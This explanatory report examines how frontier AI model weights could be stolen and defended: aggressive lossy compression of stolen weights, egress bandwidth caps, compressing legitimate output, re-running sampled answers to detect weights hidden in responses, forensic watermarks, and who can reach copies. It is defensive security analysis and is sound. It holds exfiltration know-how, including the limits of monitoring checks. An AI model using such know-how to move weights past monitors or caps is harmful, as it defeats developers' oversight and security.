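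Moving a whole model within a data centre is routine. In one of its tests, vLLM loaded the 1.45 TB version of Qwen3.8 from shared storage in 306 seconds, or about 38 Gbit/s. The bottleneck is the connection to the outside world, which a developer can restrict. Someone with physical access to the machines might avoid that connection by copying the model to a pocket-sized 2 TB drive.

### Compressing weights for theft

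Lossless compression works very well on source code but saves much less on weights, because most of their digits look random. Lossy compression, which discards some detail, shrinks weights far more. Quantisation to 4 bits is one form, and a thief may be able to compress the weights further than a developer would.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this idea in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026). A developer who compresses a model wants to run it in compressed form, so the software must read the stored weights quickly every time it produces a token. A thief has to restore the model only once, and can spend a lot of computing time doing so.

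Their method divides the tables of weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest match from a list of typical groups. The copy consists mainly of this list and a series of entry numbers. Looking up the entries roughly reconstructs the original model, and further training on ordinary text repairs some of the damage. Brown and colleagues tried the method on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They compared it with AQLM, an established compression method for models that must run while compressed. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25 out of 100.

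| Model | Bits per parameter | New method | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original score 56.5 | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, original score 70.5 | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The best result came from compressing the smaller model to 1.15 bits per weight. The compressed copy lost only 1.6 points, while AQLM's copy did no better than guessing. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. A model that started with random weights and had the same repair training scored 25.6, so the knowledge came from the compressed copy and not from the training.

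The larger model did much worse, with its score falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits. At the two milder settings, the new method was not meaningfully better than AQLM. One likely reason is that Brown and colleagues retrained the larger model on only 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller one. Because they changed both model size and the amount of retraining, the results cannot show whether a larger model would recover as well with comparable retraining.

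MMLU may also make the copies look better than they are. The paper reports a second measure, log loss, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. At 1.15 bits, the restored smaller model could still answer most of the MMLU questions that the original could, but its log loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69. This means the probability it typically gave to the correct next token fell by about a third.

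Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, might be compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. For this model they measured only numerical error, the average squared difference between the original weights and the compressed ones. Citing limited resources, they did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. Low numerical error is weak evidence that it could. Most weights in a language model are close to zero, so even replacing them all with zeros would give a small average error and leave a useless model.

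Information theory gives another reason for doubt. If the weights were independent random numbers from a bell curve, a copy that used 0.1 bits per weight would have at most about 13 per cent less squared error than replacing every weight with the average. Real weights are not completely random, and the method may exploit patterns in them, but those patterns would have to be very strong for a copy 160 times smaller to work. Nobody appears to have shown that such a copy works.

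The experiments show that developers of frontier models shouldn't assume a thief would have to copy as much data as their usual model files contain, but they don't establish how much smaller a useful copy could be. The abstract reports 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs, but the test scores support about 14-fold, on one model with less than a thousandth as many parameters as the largest open models. The paper also reports that, within one model family, numerical error was lower in larger models. This may mean that larger models are easier to compress, but the evidence has the same weakness as the Llama result.

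Compression also saves much less if the victim already stores the model in a compact format. Going from K3's 4.5 bits per parameter to 1.15 would be a fourfold reduction. A model that its developer trained to work with 4-bit weights might also tolerate further compression less well, although Brown and colleagues did not test one. NVIDIA converted K3 from one 4-bit format to another, also reducing some of its attention weights to 8 bits, and found that its scores on six difficult tests changed by less than one point on a 100-point scale. This suggests that mild compression does little harm, but it isn't evidence about compression below 4 bits.

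Retraining the smaller Qwen model took a billion tokens, only about 0.01 per cent of what its developer had used, so even a much larger repair to a stolen frontier model would cost far less than training a new one. But the thief would need a training cluster able to hold trillions of parameters. Retraining on ordinary text might restore general knowledge without restoring the skills that developers add later at great expense, such as working through a long programming task. The experiments did not measure such skills.

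A developer might also make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues retrained a small model so that the rows of its tables were less alike, which leaves fewer patterns for compression to use. The gain was a modest 3 to 10 per cent.

### A simple model of the risk

To estimate what compression is worth to a thief, Brown and colleagues use a model with two steps. The first gives the length of the theft:

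days needed = size of the copy in bits ÷ usable outbound bits per day

The second gives the chance of finishing undetected. If defenders have a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through one day, and 0.999 × 0.999 for two days. In general:

chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days

All the inputs are assumptions. The paper considers a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 2.88 × 10^13 bits (3.6 TB), although OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. The intruder already controls an inference server but has no physical access to it. In the most restrictive case, where the service produces only text, the intruder can use 4.8 × 10^9 outbound bits a day. This is about 0.02 per cent of the text that the service sends to its 100 million daily users, and roughly the speed of a 1990s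 dial-up modem.

Under these assumptions, the full copy takes 6,000 days, or more than sixteen years, and has a 0.25 per cent chance of success. A copy 32 times smaller takes about 188 days and has an 83 per cent chance of success. The table's first and last rows show these cases. The middle rows apply the same formula to a 4-bit copy and to the smallest copy that kept nearly all of its MMLU score in the experiments. The last column shows the results if detection is ten times as likely.

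| Copy | Size | Days | Success at 0.1% detection a day | Success at 1% detection a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, full size | 3.6 TB | 6,000 | 0.25% | practically zero |
| 4 bits | 0.9 TB | 1,500 | 22% | practically zero |
| 1.15 bits | 0.26 TB | 431 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 bits, 32 times smaller | 0.11 TB | 188 | 83% | 15% |

The 83 per cent figure needs qualifying, because half a bit per parameter is slightly below the lowest level in the paper's main tests, and even the small model lost eight points at 0.58 bits. The thief in the last row would probably end up with a damaged model.

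The detection rate also favours the thief. At 0.1 per cent a day, an intruder would go unnoticed for an average of 1,000 days, longer than in any of the known source code thefts, including the one at F5. A rate of 1 per cent gives an average of 100 days, which is closer to what happened at Microsoft. But the known cases are a biased sample, because they include only intrusions that somebody eventually noticed. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that their model leaves out the intruder's higher level of activity, which might raise the daily chance of detection, and the computing work of compressing the weights on the victim's machines, which could also give the intruder away.

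The result depends just as heavily on how much data the service normally sends out. If each user also receives one image a day, there are 51 times as many usable bits under the paper's assumptions. Stealing the full, uncompressed copy then takes about 118 days and has an 89 per cent chance of success, slightly higher than for the 32-fold compressed copy sent through the text-only service. The same compression shortens the 118 days to less than four. The paper's headline claim that compression cuts a theft from months to days fits this kind of case. For the text-only service, compression cuts the time from sixteen years to six months.

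## Can the size of model weights be used to stop their theft?

Defenders can slow the theft of model weights with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network or how fast it can leave. Large AI services now send out so much text that a limit alone can't rule out the theft of their weights, but it can make copying them take weeks or months instead of hours. A thief can shorten that time by compressing the weights.

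### How an egress limit works

The cap should apply to every connection through which data can leave the network that holds the weights. Equipment there counts outgoing bytes, but not incoming data such as users' prompts, and slows or blocks the traffic when the count gets too high. The equipment doesn't need to recognise the weights, so encrypting or disguising them doesn't help a thief. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB.

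Suppose a developer caps outbound traffic at 100 GB a day. An intruder who used the whole allowance could copy a 2 TB model in 20 days, but customers would get no answers and the company would notice almost at once. An intruder who used only 1 per cent of the allowance would need 2,000 days, about five and a half years, which gives the defenders many chances to find the intruder and stop the copy before it is complete.

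The same cap would hardly affect a theft of source code. A thief would need 35 seconds to send out a million lines of code, or 40 MB, at the full rate, and under an hour at 1 per cent of it. To make that theft last 20 days, the company would have to cap its outbound traffic at 2 MB a day, about the text of four novels.

A delay helps only if defenders notice the intruder before it ends, and the intruders at F5 and in Microsoft's email went unnoticed for more than 20 days. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish thefts that finish before anyone can react from those that last days or weeks, which gives a security team time to step in. They add that if a theft takes many months, the model may no longer be worth having.

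### Anthropic's egress controls

At least one developer has adopted such a cap. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures that the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. The more than 100 new measures included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold the company's model weights. Many of the other measures, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic considered the bandwidth controls more experimental.

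When unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower its bandwidth limits over time until an intruder would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's network. It thought it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

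The report gives no figure for the limits and no test results, so outsiders can't calculate how long copying the weights would take. Anthropic designed the measures to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It did not claim they would stop a state operation aimed specifically at the company, or an employee with access to the systems that handle the weights.

To control outbound traffic, Anthropic first had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. It says this improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, a benefit that did not depend on a tight limit. Anthropic's later Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, sets a broader security aim that includes preventing sabotage and manipulation of its models as well as theft.

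### Greenblatt's argument about lifetime output

A cap can be tighter if legitimate traffic is small compared with the weights. In the extreme case, a developer could limit the total data a model's servers ever send out to less than the size of the model. Even an intruder who controlled all the servers could not then send out a full copy.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that the size of the weights might be used to stop the theft of a developer's best model. He reasoned that if a developer expected this model to process vastly more tokens in use than in training, it would usually do better to put more of its computing power into training a better model. He therefore expected the model to process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training.

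Greenblatt then applied the Chinchilla scaling rule of thumb, by which the most efficient training run uses about 20 tokens for each parameter. A trillion-parameter model would train on 20 trillion tokens and might process ten times as many in use, or 200 trillion. Most of those would probably be prompts, which never have to leave the data centre. If a tenth were output, the model would produce 20 trillion tokens in its lifetime. At about 4 bytes each, that is 80 TB of plain text, or 40 times the model's 2 TB of weights. He estimated that, in general, a model's lifetime output would probably exceed its weights by no more than a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

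The argument is weaker for a developer's cheaper models. Because small models cost less to run, developers often train one on far more than 20 tokens per parameter and then use it to generate a very large amount of text. The model's weights are therefore small compared with its total output.

Greenblatt gave about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent any theft that did not breach the data centre's physical security. He gave about 60 per cent to the weaker claim that limiting uploads and compressing the output would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. These were personal guesses. He described himself as not a security expert and had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours on the idea.

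The lower figure excludes physical theft because a network cap can't stop someone from carrying out a drive. To prevent this, Greenblatt suggested a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups of five and watch one another. He also wanted cables that physically can't send the whole model quickly, in case the software that enforces the cap failed. These measures would be expensive, but an intruder who could otherwise work from another country would have to get somebody into the building.

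A developer also has legitimate reasons to move large files. It has to copy a finished model from the training cluster to the data centres that serve customers, and each copy is as large as the stolen copy that the cap is meant to block. Greenblatt proposed carrying the weights there on physical storage, which is practical for occasional releases but awkward for a developer that often updates many sites. Researchers who run big experiments on the model could use machines in an adjoining data centre with its own upload limit, so most of their results would never reach the outside network.

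He also suggested a way to hinder thefts that are slow but still possible. Many parts of a language model can swap places without changing its answers, so a developer could reshuffle them regularly. Pieces copied on different days would then no longer fit together unless the thief worked out how to realign them.

A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop an intruder from using the model inside the data centre, because its answers are small enough to send out under the cap. Greenblatt thought this would be much less harmful than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems. An intruder might also train a smaller imitation of the model inside the data centre and steal that instead. Greenblatt thought the training would be hard to hide, since it would occupy many GPUs for a long time.

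### Shrinking the legitimate output

A developer can set a lower cap on outgoing data if it compresses the model's answers. Greenblatt proposed doing this with a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. One copy runs next to the strong model in the inner data centre, and another runs outside the capped network. Both predict each token of the answer, so the data centre only has to send what the weak model fails to predict.

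The technique is called arithmetic coding. A token takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the weak model assigned to it. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 98 per cent takes about 0.03 bits, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits. Plain text takes about 32 bits per token.

Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token was plausible but called himself "radically uncertain". In a small experiment for his post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token with models that always chose their most likely token. The results suggested that reaching 0.1 bits would take further measures, such as training the strong model to give more predictable answers.

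Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on real conversations between people and chatbots. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the weak model and gave it add-ons trained on particular topics. When software chose the add-on from the prompt alone, the compressed text averaged about 1.4 bits per token, roughly half as many as without add-ons. Ordinary compression software used four or five times as many bits.

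A practical weakness of the method is that both copies of the weak model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and different machines round numbers slightly differently. One mismatch can garble the rest of an answer. Rinberg and colleagues describe partial remedies but no complete solution.

They saved more by changing the answers themselves. When they asked the strong model to rewrite its solutions to competition math problems as briefly as possible, the compressed size fell by almost half. The rewritten text was about a quarter as long, but it was harder to compress because it lacked predictable phrases such as "Step 1". Accuracy changed little when they picked the most compressible version. They did not measure whether the shorter solutions were clear or explained the problem well.

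In their most extreme method, a small model outside the capped network drafts an answer and puts ten yes/no questions about it to a large model inside. The small model then uses the replies to revise its draft. The questions travel inwards, so only the ten bits of replies count towards the egress limit. A full answer from the large model would have taken thousands of bits.

The paper reports that this fixed 23 to 72 per cent of the small model's mistakes on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Some of that improvement came from letting the small model check its own work, so Rinberg and colleagues also had it answer its own questions as a comparison. The table shows both results for problems that the small model got wrong and a stronger model got right.

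| Test | Problems | Fixed with its own answers | Fixed with the large model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Competition algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Competition geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Competition number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
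| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The 72 per cent comes from only 12 problems. Across all 557, the large model's replies led to about 118 corrections and the small model's own replies to about 107, so the ten bits added only about 11. The large model also saw the correct solution before it replied, which it wouldn't in real use.

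Results on programs and expert questions improved more when the large model also wrote the yes/no questions. But those questions would have to leave the capped network, and they would take up far more than ten bits. Rinberg and colleagues imagine a layered service in which the most capable model sends only yes/no replies and a weaker one writes the text that customers see. Judging by these results, customers would mostly be getting the weaker model. Open-ended work, such as writing or giving advice, remains untested.

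Compressing text to 1.4 bits per token is therefore the more useful finding. It allows caps about 20 times tighter than plain text would, without changing what customers read. Thieves could also use it to send out stolen documents in fewer bits. Weights are much harder to compress than text, so the method does more to protect a model than to protect written know-how.

### The estimate and published token volumes

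Greenblatt imagined that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. At 0.1 bits per token, those 8 × 10^14 tokens would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the 100 TB that he expected the weights to occupy. But the largest open models of 2026 take up only 1.5 to 5 TB, so the books would be two to seven times as large as the weights of such a model, even at 0.1 bits per token. At 1.4 bits per token, the books would take up 140 TB.

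Greenblatt's figure for actual use came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in early 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. The figures announced in October 2025 were larger. OpenAI said developers were putting 6 billion tokens a minute through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models, and Google reported more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products.

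The 2025 figures include input as well as output, so the table assumes that a tenth of the tokens were output. It counts 4 bytes per token for plain text and compares six months of output with a 2 TB model.

| Published volume | Output tokens a day | Plain text a day | Six months as plain text | Six months at 1.4 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2024 | 0.13 trillion | 0.5 TB | 49 times the weights | 2 times the weights |
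| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 0.86 trillion | 3.5 TB | 320 times | 14 times |
| Google, October 2025 | 4.3 trillion | 17 TB | 1,600 times | 69 times |

Greenblatt's general claim holds up, since even Google's output as plain text is only about three orders of magnitude larger than the weights. The strongest version of his proposal fails, because a developer with these volumes could not keep six months of output below the size of a 2 TB model, even with good compression. The output of a single flagship would be lower, since these totals cover many models, including small ones. But volumes have probably grown since, and a thief might compress the 2 TB of weights to a quarter of that size or less. The numbers fit his 60 per cent claim better than his 25 per cent one.

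Images, audio and video make the problem worse, as Brown and colleagues' scenario with one image per user per day showed. A 1 MB image takes up as much space as 250,000 tokens of uncompressed text, and compressing text with a weaker model doesn't shrink the image. A developer can reduce the problem by running its image and video generators on separate servers, so that the servers with the main language model send only text. This doesn't work if a single model produces both text and other media.

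### Checking answers against the model

An intruder who controls an inference server might try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers that customers receive. The stolen data would then count as ordinary traffic under the cap. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) propose to catch this by rerunning a random sample of the answers on a separate, trusted server.

The check is possible because the randomness in a model's answers is repeatable. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens.

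In practice, small rounding differences between machines sometimes change which token is chosen. In the experiments, this could happen for only about 2 per cent of tokens. An honest server could produce only one token at each of the other positions, so an intruder could not change those tokens without risking detection.

This lets the defender calculate an upper limit on how much information an intruder could hide. A position with only one acceptable token can carry none, and a position with two can carry at most one bit. The limit holds whatever method the intruder uses, so it is more reliable than filters that look for strange text.

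Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they found that less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers could be hidden data that escaped the check. In their example, a service sends out 1 TB of data a day and an intruder wants to steal a 1 TB model. This would take one day if the intruder could use all the traffic, and more than 200 days under the check.

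One day is an extreme starting point, because customers would receive nothing but stolen data. Brown and colleagues had assumed that an intruder could use only about 0.02 per cent of a service's text. The limit in the experiments is about 25 times looser and has the advantage of being based on measurements, although the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing.

The protection also weakens as the service grows. If OpenAI's API sent out 3.5 TB of text a day, as in the table above, 0.5 per cent of that would be about 17 GB. At that rate, an intruder could copy a 2 TB model in just under four months and a 4-bit version of it in about a month. A developer would still need other ways of finding the intruder within that time.

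Rechecking the answers takes much less computing time than producing them did. The verification server already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once, while the original server had to produce them one after another. Rechecking also requires only a sample of the messages. If 1 per cent of messages contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

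How well the check would work at scale depends on its rate of false alarms. The paper gives this rate as below 1 per cent in the abstract but as 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions. For a billion honest tokens, the first figure would mean up to 10 million false alarms and the second 100,000. At either rate, a single flagged token would be very weak evidence of theft, so a security team would have to look for patterns across many of them.

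The check works only if the logs are complete and unaltered, the verification server is uncompromised, and the intruder can't predict which answers the server will pick or influence the seeds. Someone who has taken over the inference servers may well have got into some of these other systems too, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verification server on separate hardware under a separate team. They also assume that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, such as a drive or an employee's laptop.

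The method detects a theft but blocks it only if the developer holds back each answer until it passes the check. The experiments also used standard text generation, whereas many commercial services speed this up by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to approve. Some versions of this technique accept several different tokens at the same position, which leaves more room to hide data. The paper's acknowledgements mention someone's insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", so at least one organisation seems to have tried it.

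### Forensic watermarks

After a model's weights are stolen, a forensic watermark, like the one Mistral reported in the leaked Miqu model, may help the owner identify the copy. The owner makes tiny changes to the weights in a secret pattern, then looks for that pattern in any suspicious file.

Changes too small to affect a model's answers can still be easy to detect. In a simple version, a developer shifts each of a billion weights up or down at random by a thousandth of their typical size and records the pattern. To test a file, the developer multiplies each weight by +1 or −1 according to the pattern and adds them up. In an unmarked model, the positive and negative values mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 32,000 times the typical weight. In a marked model, the shifts all add in the same direction, bringing the total to a million times the typical weight, about 30 times as large.

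A developer can often recognise a close copy of its model without a watermark, by comparing it with the original. But a watermark can also identify which copy leaked, if the developer puts a different one in each server's or customer's copy. That could help investigators find how an intruder got in, and it might deter a customer from passing on the model, as one of Mistral's customers did.

The test requires all or a large part of the stolen file. If a state service ran a stolen model on its own machines and never published it, the owner would have nothing to test.

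Brown and colleagues studied forensic watermarks alongside their compression experiments and judged that they are effective and require few resources, but did not test them against a thief who deliberately tries to remove the mark. Rounding the weights to fewer bits produces errors unrelated to the watermark's secret pattern, so a strong mark should survive it. A thief who suspects a watermark could also retrain the model or reshuffle its parts, as Greenblatt suggests defenders do. The owner would then have to undo the reshuffling before the simple test for the watermark could work.

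## Where are the copies kept, and who can reach them?

Copies of source code are kept wherever programmers work, including on their laptops, so a thief can choose among hundreds or thousands of employees to target. Weights may exist on even more machines, but nearly all of these are servers, and few people have a reason to open the files on them. To steal weights, a thief has to target the few people with privileged access, or the machines and software that load the model.

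### Copies of source code

A programmer who joins a project usually starts by cloning its repository, which puts the files and their full history on a laptop or a rented development machine. An intruder who controls that laptop can read the clone without contacting the repository server, so the server's logs show nothing unusual. The clone also stays on the laptop after the programmer moves to another project, unless somebody deletes it.

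Automated systems make more copies. When a programmer submits a change, a build system fetches the code, compiles it and runs tests. Build machines often keep the code between jobs to save time, and some hold the passwords needed to publish the finished program. Backups preserve old versions of the code, including files the company has since removed.

Other copies are outside the company. Contractors may have clones on computers that their own employers manage. Many companies pay a service such as GitHub to host their repositories, so anyone who takes over a company's account there can copy them, as happened in the NovelAI break-in. AI coding assistants usually send their providers the code relevant to a question, and some index whole repositories.

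Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict several of these routes. At the third of their five insight security levels, staff may not do AI research on personal devices or plug in external drives. At the fourth, they may not use coding assistants that run on someone else's servers. A company can also have its programmers work on remote machines that send only the picture to their screens. This leaves fewer copies to steal, but the programmers can still read the code, and so can an intruder watching through one of their accounts.

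### Weights in RAND's five environments

Nevo and colleagues identify five environments where a developer must protect weights: training, research, internal deployment, public API deployment and on-premises deployment. One model can be in all five at once.

During training, the cluster often holds several complete copies of the model in its GPUs' memory. Each copy processes different text, and the training software combines the resulting corrections to the weights. The cluster also saves checkpoints to shared or cloud storage. A 90-day run that saved a 14 TB checkpoint every three hours would produce 720 of them, or about 10,000 TB, so developers have good reason to delete most of them. The last few checkpoints are nearly as valuable as the finished model.

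Researchers are the hardest users to restrict. They retrain finished models for new purposes and study what happens inside them, and Nevo and colleagues note that many popular tools for this work give the user full access to the weights. From SL3 upward, they want every authorised user to work through an interface that makes copying difficult, and they suggest three kinds:

- The researcher can use only functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns text. Even a function that returns a single weight is unsafe, because a program can call it again and again until it has them all.
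- The researcher can run any code on a protected server, but can take out only a small amount of data, such as 1 GB a month.
- The researcher can work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

The monthly quota works well against one dishonest researcher, who would need more than 40 years to take out a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter (500 GB). But RAND's example allows for 50 accounts, and an intruder who controlled all of them could finish in ten months.

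In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write code. Like customers who use the public API, they need the model's answers but not its weights. The API environment probably has the most copies, because a popular service needs many inference servers, often in several regions of the world so that answers arrive quickly. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), which produces modified weights that the developer has to store.

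In on-premises deployment, a customer runs the model on its own machines. The developer can set conditions in a contract, but the customer's staff control the building and often the software. The Miqu leak began with a customer's on-premises copy.

### Why a running model's weights are exposed

A frontier model is too large for a single GPU. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes up 1 TB, while a large recent GPU has about 192 GB of memory. A server with eight of them has about 1.5 TB, enough for the weights and the temporary data of many conversations. The software gives each GPU a part of the model. In the toy layer described earlier, one GPU could hold the row for output 1 and another the rows for outputs 2 and 3. Each would calculate its own outputs and then share them with the other. An intruder who can read only one GPU's memory therefore gets a fraction of the model,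 but one who controls the whole server can reach every part.

A developer can encrypt weights in storage and on their way between data centres, so that only someone with the key can read them. But an ordinary GPU can't calculate with the encrypted numbers. To multiply an input of 4 by a weight of 0.25, it needs the actual number 0.25. The server therefore fetches the key, decrypts the weights as it loads them, and normally keeps them unencrypted in memory for as long as the model runs. Mathematical methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model.

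Source code is similarly exposed while a programmer has it open in an editor. But a person is using each exposed copy of the code, whereas an inference server can run for weeks without anyone needing to log in.

### Why weights can stay on servers

From SL2 upward, RAND requires developers to store weights only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices, and nobody may turn them into an ordinary file that can be freely copied. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, this removes whole categories of attack, because stealing or infecting an employee's laptop no longer yields a copy directly.

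Nevo and colleagues recognise that the rule is hard to enforce, because a researcher may copy a model to another server for an experiment and forget about it. They want developers either to make such copies technically impossible or to search the network for them regularly. An attacker who finds one forgotten, weakly protected copy can steal the model even if security is good everywhere else.

The rule is relatively easy for a developer to follow, because so few people need to read the weights. It would not work for algorithmic insights, which are also in documents and in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider complete isolation of insights extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. They recommend dividing the know-how so that each employee knows only some of it. They also don't organise their protections by environment, because an insight has no fixed set of locations.

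Source code is somewhere in between. A company can keep the files on servers, but not what its programmers learn from reading them.

### An illustrative count

No developer appears to have published a full inventory of its copies. The table below describes a hypothetical company with 1,000 programmers, 50 contractors and a single trillion-parameter model, which it serves from 2,000 inference servers in ten regions. All the figures are invented except the 20 people who can copy the weights, which is RAND's recommended maximum at SL3.

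| Illustrative count | Source code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Main store, mirrors and backups | 33 | 3 |
| Regional stores | 0 | 10 |
| Build machines or research servers | 200 | 5 |
| Laptops | 1,050 | 0 |
| Inference servers | 0 | 2,000 |
| All machine copies | 1,283 | 2,018 |
| People who can copy everything as part of their job | 1,050 | 20 |
| Others who might reach a copy through the machines or their software | 50 | 500 |

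The weights are on more machines than the code, but about fifty times as many people can copy the code in their normal work as can copy the weights. The ratio falls to about two to one when counting everyone who might reach a copy indirectly, such as data centre technicians and engineers who maintain the servers' software.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 20. If a company let 200 researchers read the weights freely, only about five times as many people could copy the code as the weights. The table also leaves out old checkpoints and the inference code on the servers. AI developers write much of their software in Python, which runs without a separate compiling step, so that part of the source code may also be on all 2,000 inference servers.

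### Access paths to the weights

There are at least five ways for a person to reach the weights, and a developer needs different controls for each.

| Access path | Why it leads to the weights | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with direct permission | Their work includes opening or copying the files | Few people, approval by a colleague, time limits |
| Automated service accounts | Servers use them to fetch and decrypt the weights | Narrow permissions, alerts for unusual use |
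| People who can change the servers' code | Their code runs alongside the decrypted weights | Review by a second person, a record of who made each change |
| Cloud and data centre staff | They manage or physically handle the machines | Guards, locked-down hardware, confidential computing |
| Hardware suppliers | Their chips and built-in software process the weights | Vetted suppliers, audits of the built-in software |

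Two-person authorisation is the best-described control on staff who have direct permission to access the weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* said in July 2023 that the company was introducing it, and Anthropic explained in May 2025 how it works. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person has to approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires after a limited time. An intruder who has taken over one employee's account would therefore still need to deceive or compromise someone else.

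Requiring two employees to approve access works less well for service accounts, which are accounts that programs use. An inference server has to load the weights whenever it restarts, and a large service can't wait for approval each time. The developer has to trust the software that uses the account, so anyone who can change that software may be able to reach the weights.

Anthropic has tightened its rules for code changes. It requires extra reviews for some of them, names a team responsible for each critical part of the code, and has programmers sign their changes cryptographically, so that an intruder can't easily pass off a change as someone else's. It also uses its model, Claude, to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Its planned improvements in 2025 included reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls, so some evidently remained.

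Nevo and colleagues would require at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, even in an emergency. At SL4 they add a waiting period, for example 24 hours. Without it, an intruder who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a harmful change from one and approve it from the other while both employees were asleep.

Hardware suppliers are harder to check because a GPU or network card comes with built-in software that the buyer usually can't inspect. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires an audit of this software for all hardware, and in 2024 Nevo and colleagues called GPUs and network cards a particularly large gap.

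### How many people should have access

At SL3, RAND recommends limiting how many people have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on them under a tight limit on output, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. The same person can have more than one kind of access.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about limiting how many people have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer can't secure its weights unless it cuts that number to the low tens. Others thought a cut that large was unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. Nevo and colleagues suggest that better interfaces would ease the conflict, because a researcher who can run experiments but can't copy the model adds less risk.

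*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the security of frontier AI companies at about SL3. This is an outsider's estimate. One way to check it would be to look at how many people can reach each company's weights, but no leading developer appears to publish that number.

The article also describes a reported incident in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. The group apparently used the model but did not steal its weights. If a contractor's permission to send prompts leaks, outsiders can use the model, but the weights stay on the server.

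### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. The three companies run the model in their own data centres, so many people outside Anthropic work near machines that hold its weights. In November 2025, when Microsoft joined the other two, critics and Anthropic employees argued publicly over whether this meant Anthropic failed to meet its own security standard.

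The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", explicitly including attempts by corporate espionage teams. The critics argued that a senior executive at one of the cloud companies could order such a team to take the weights. The team would have free access to the data centre and could alter the records of who had been there. Competent specialists with unlimited physical access to a running server could probably extract the weights from its memory. Google and Microsoft would also have a motive, because they develop AI models too.

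The main critic put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6 per cent. He complained that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, but he did not call its decision to use their data centres reckless.

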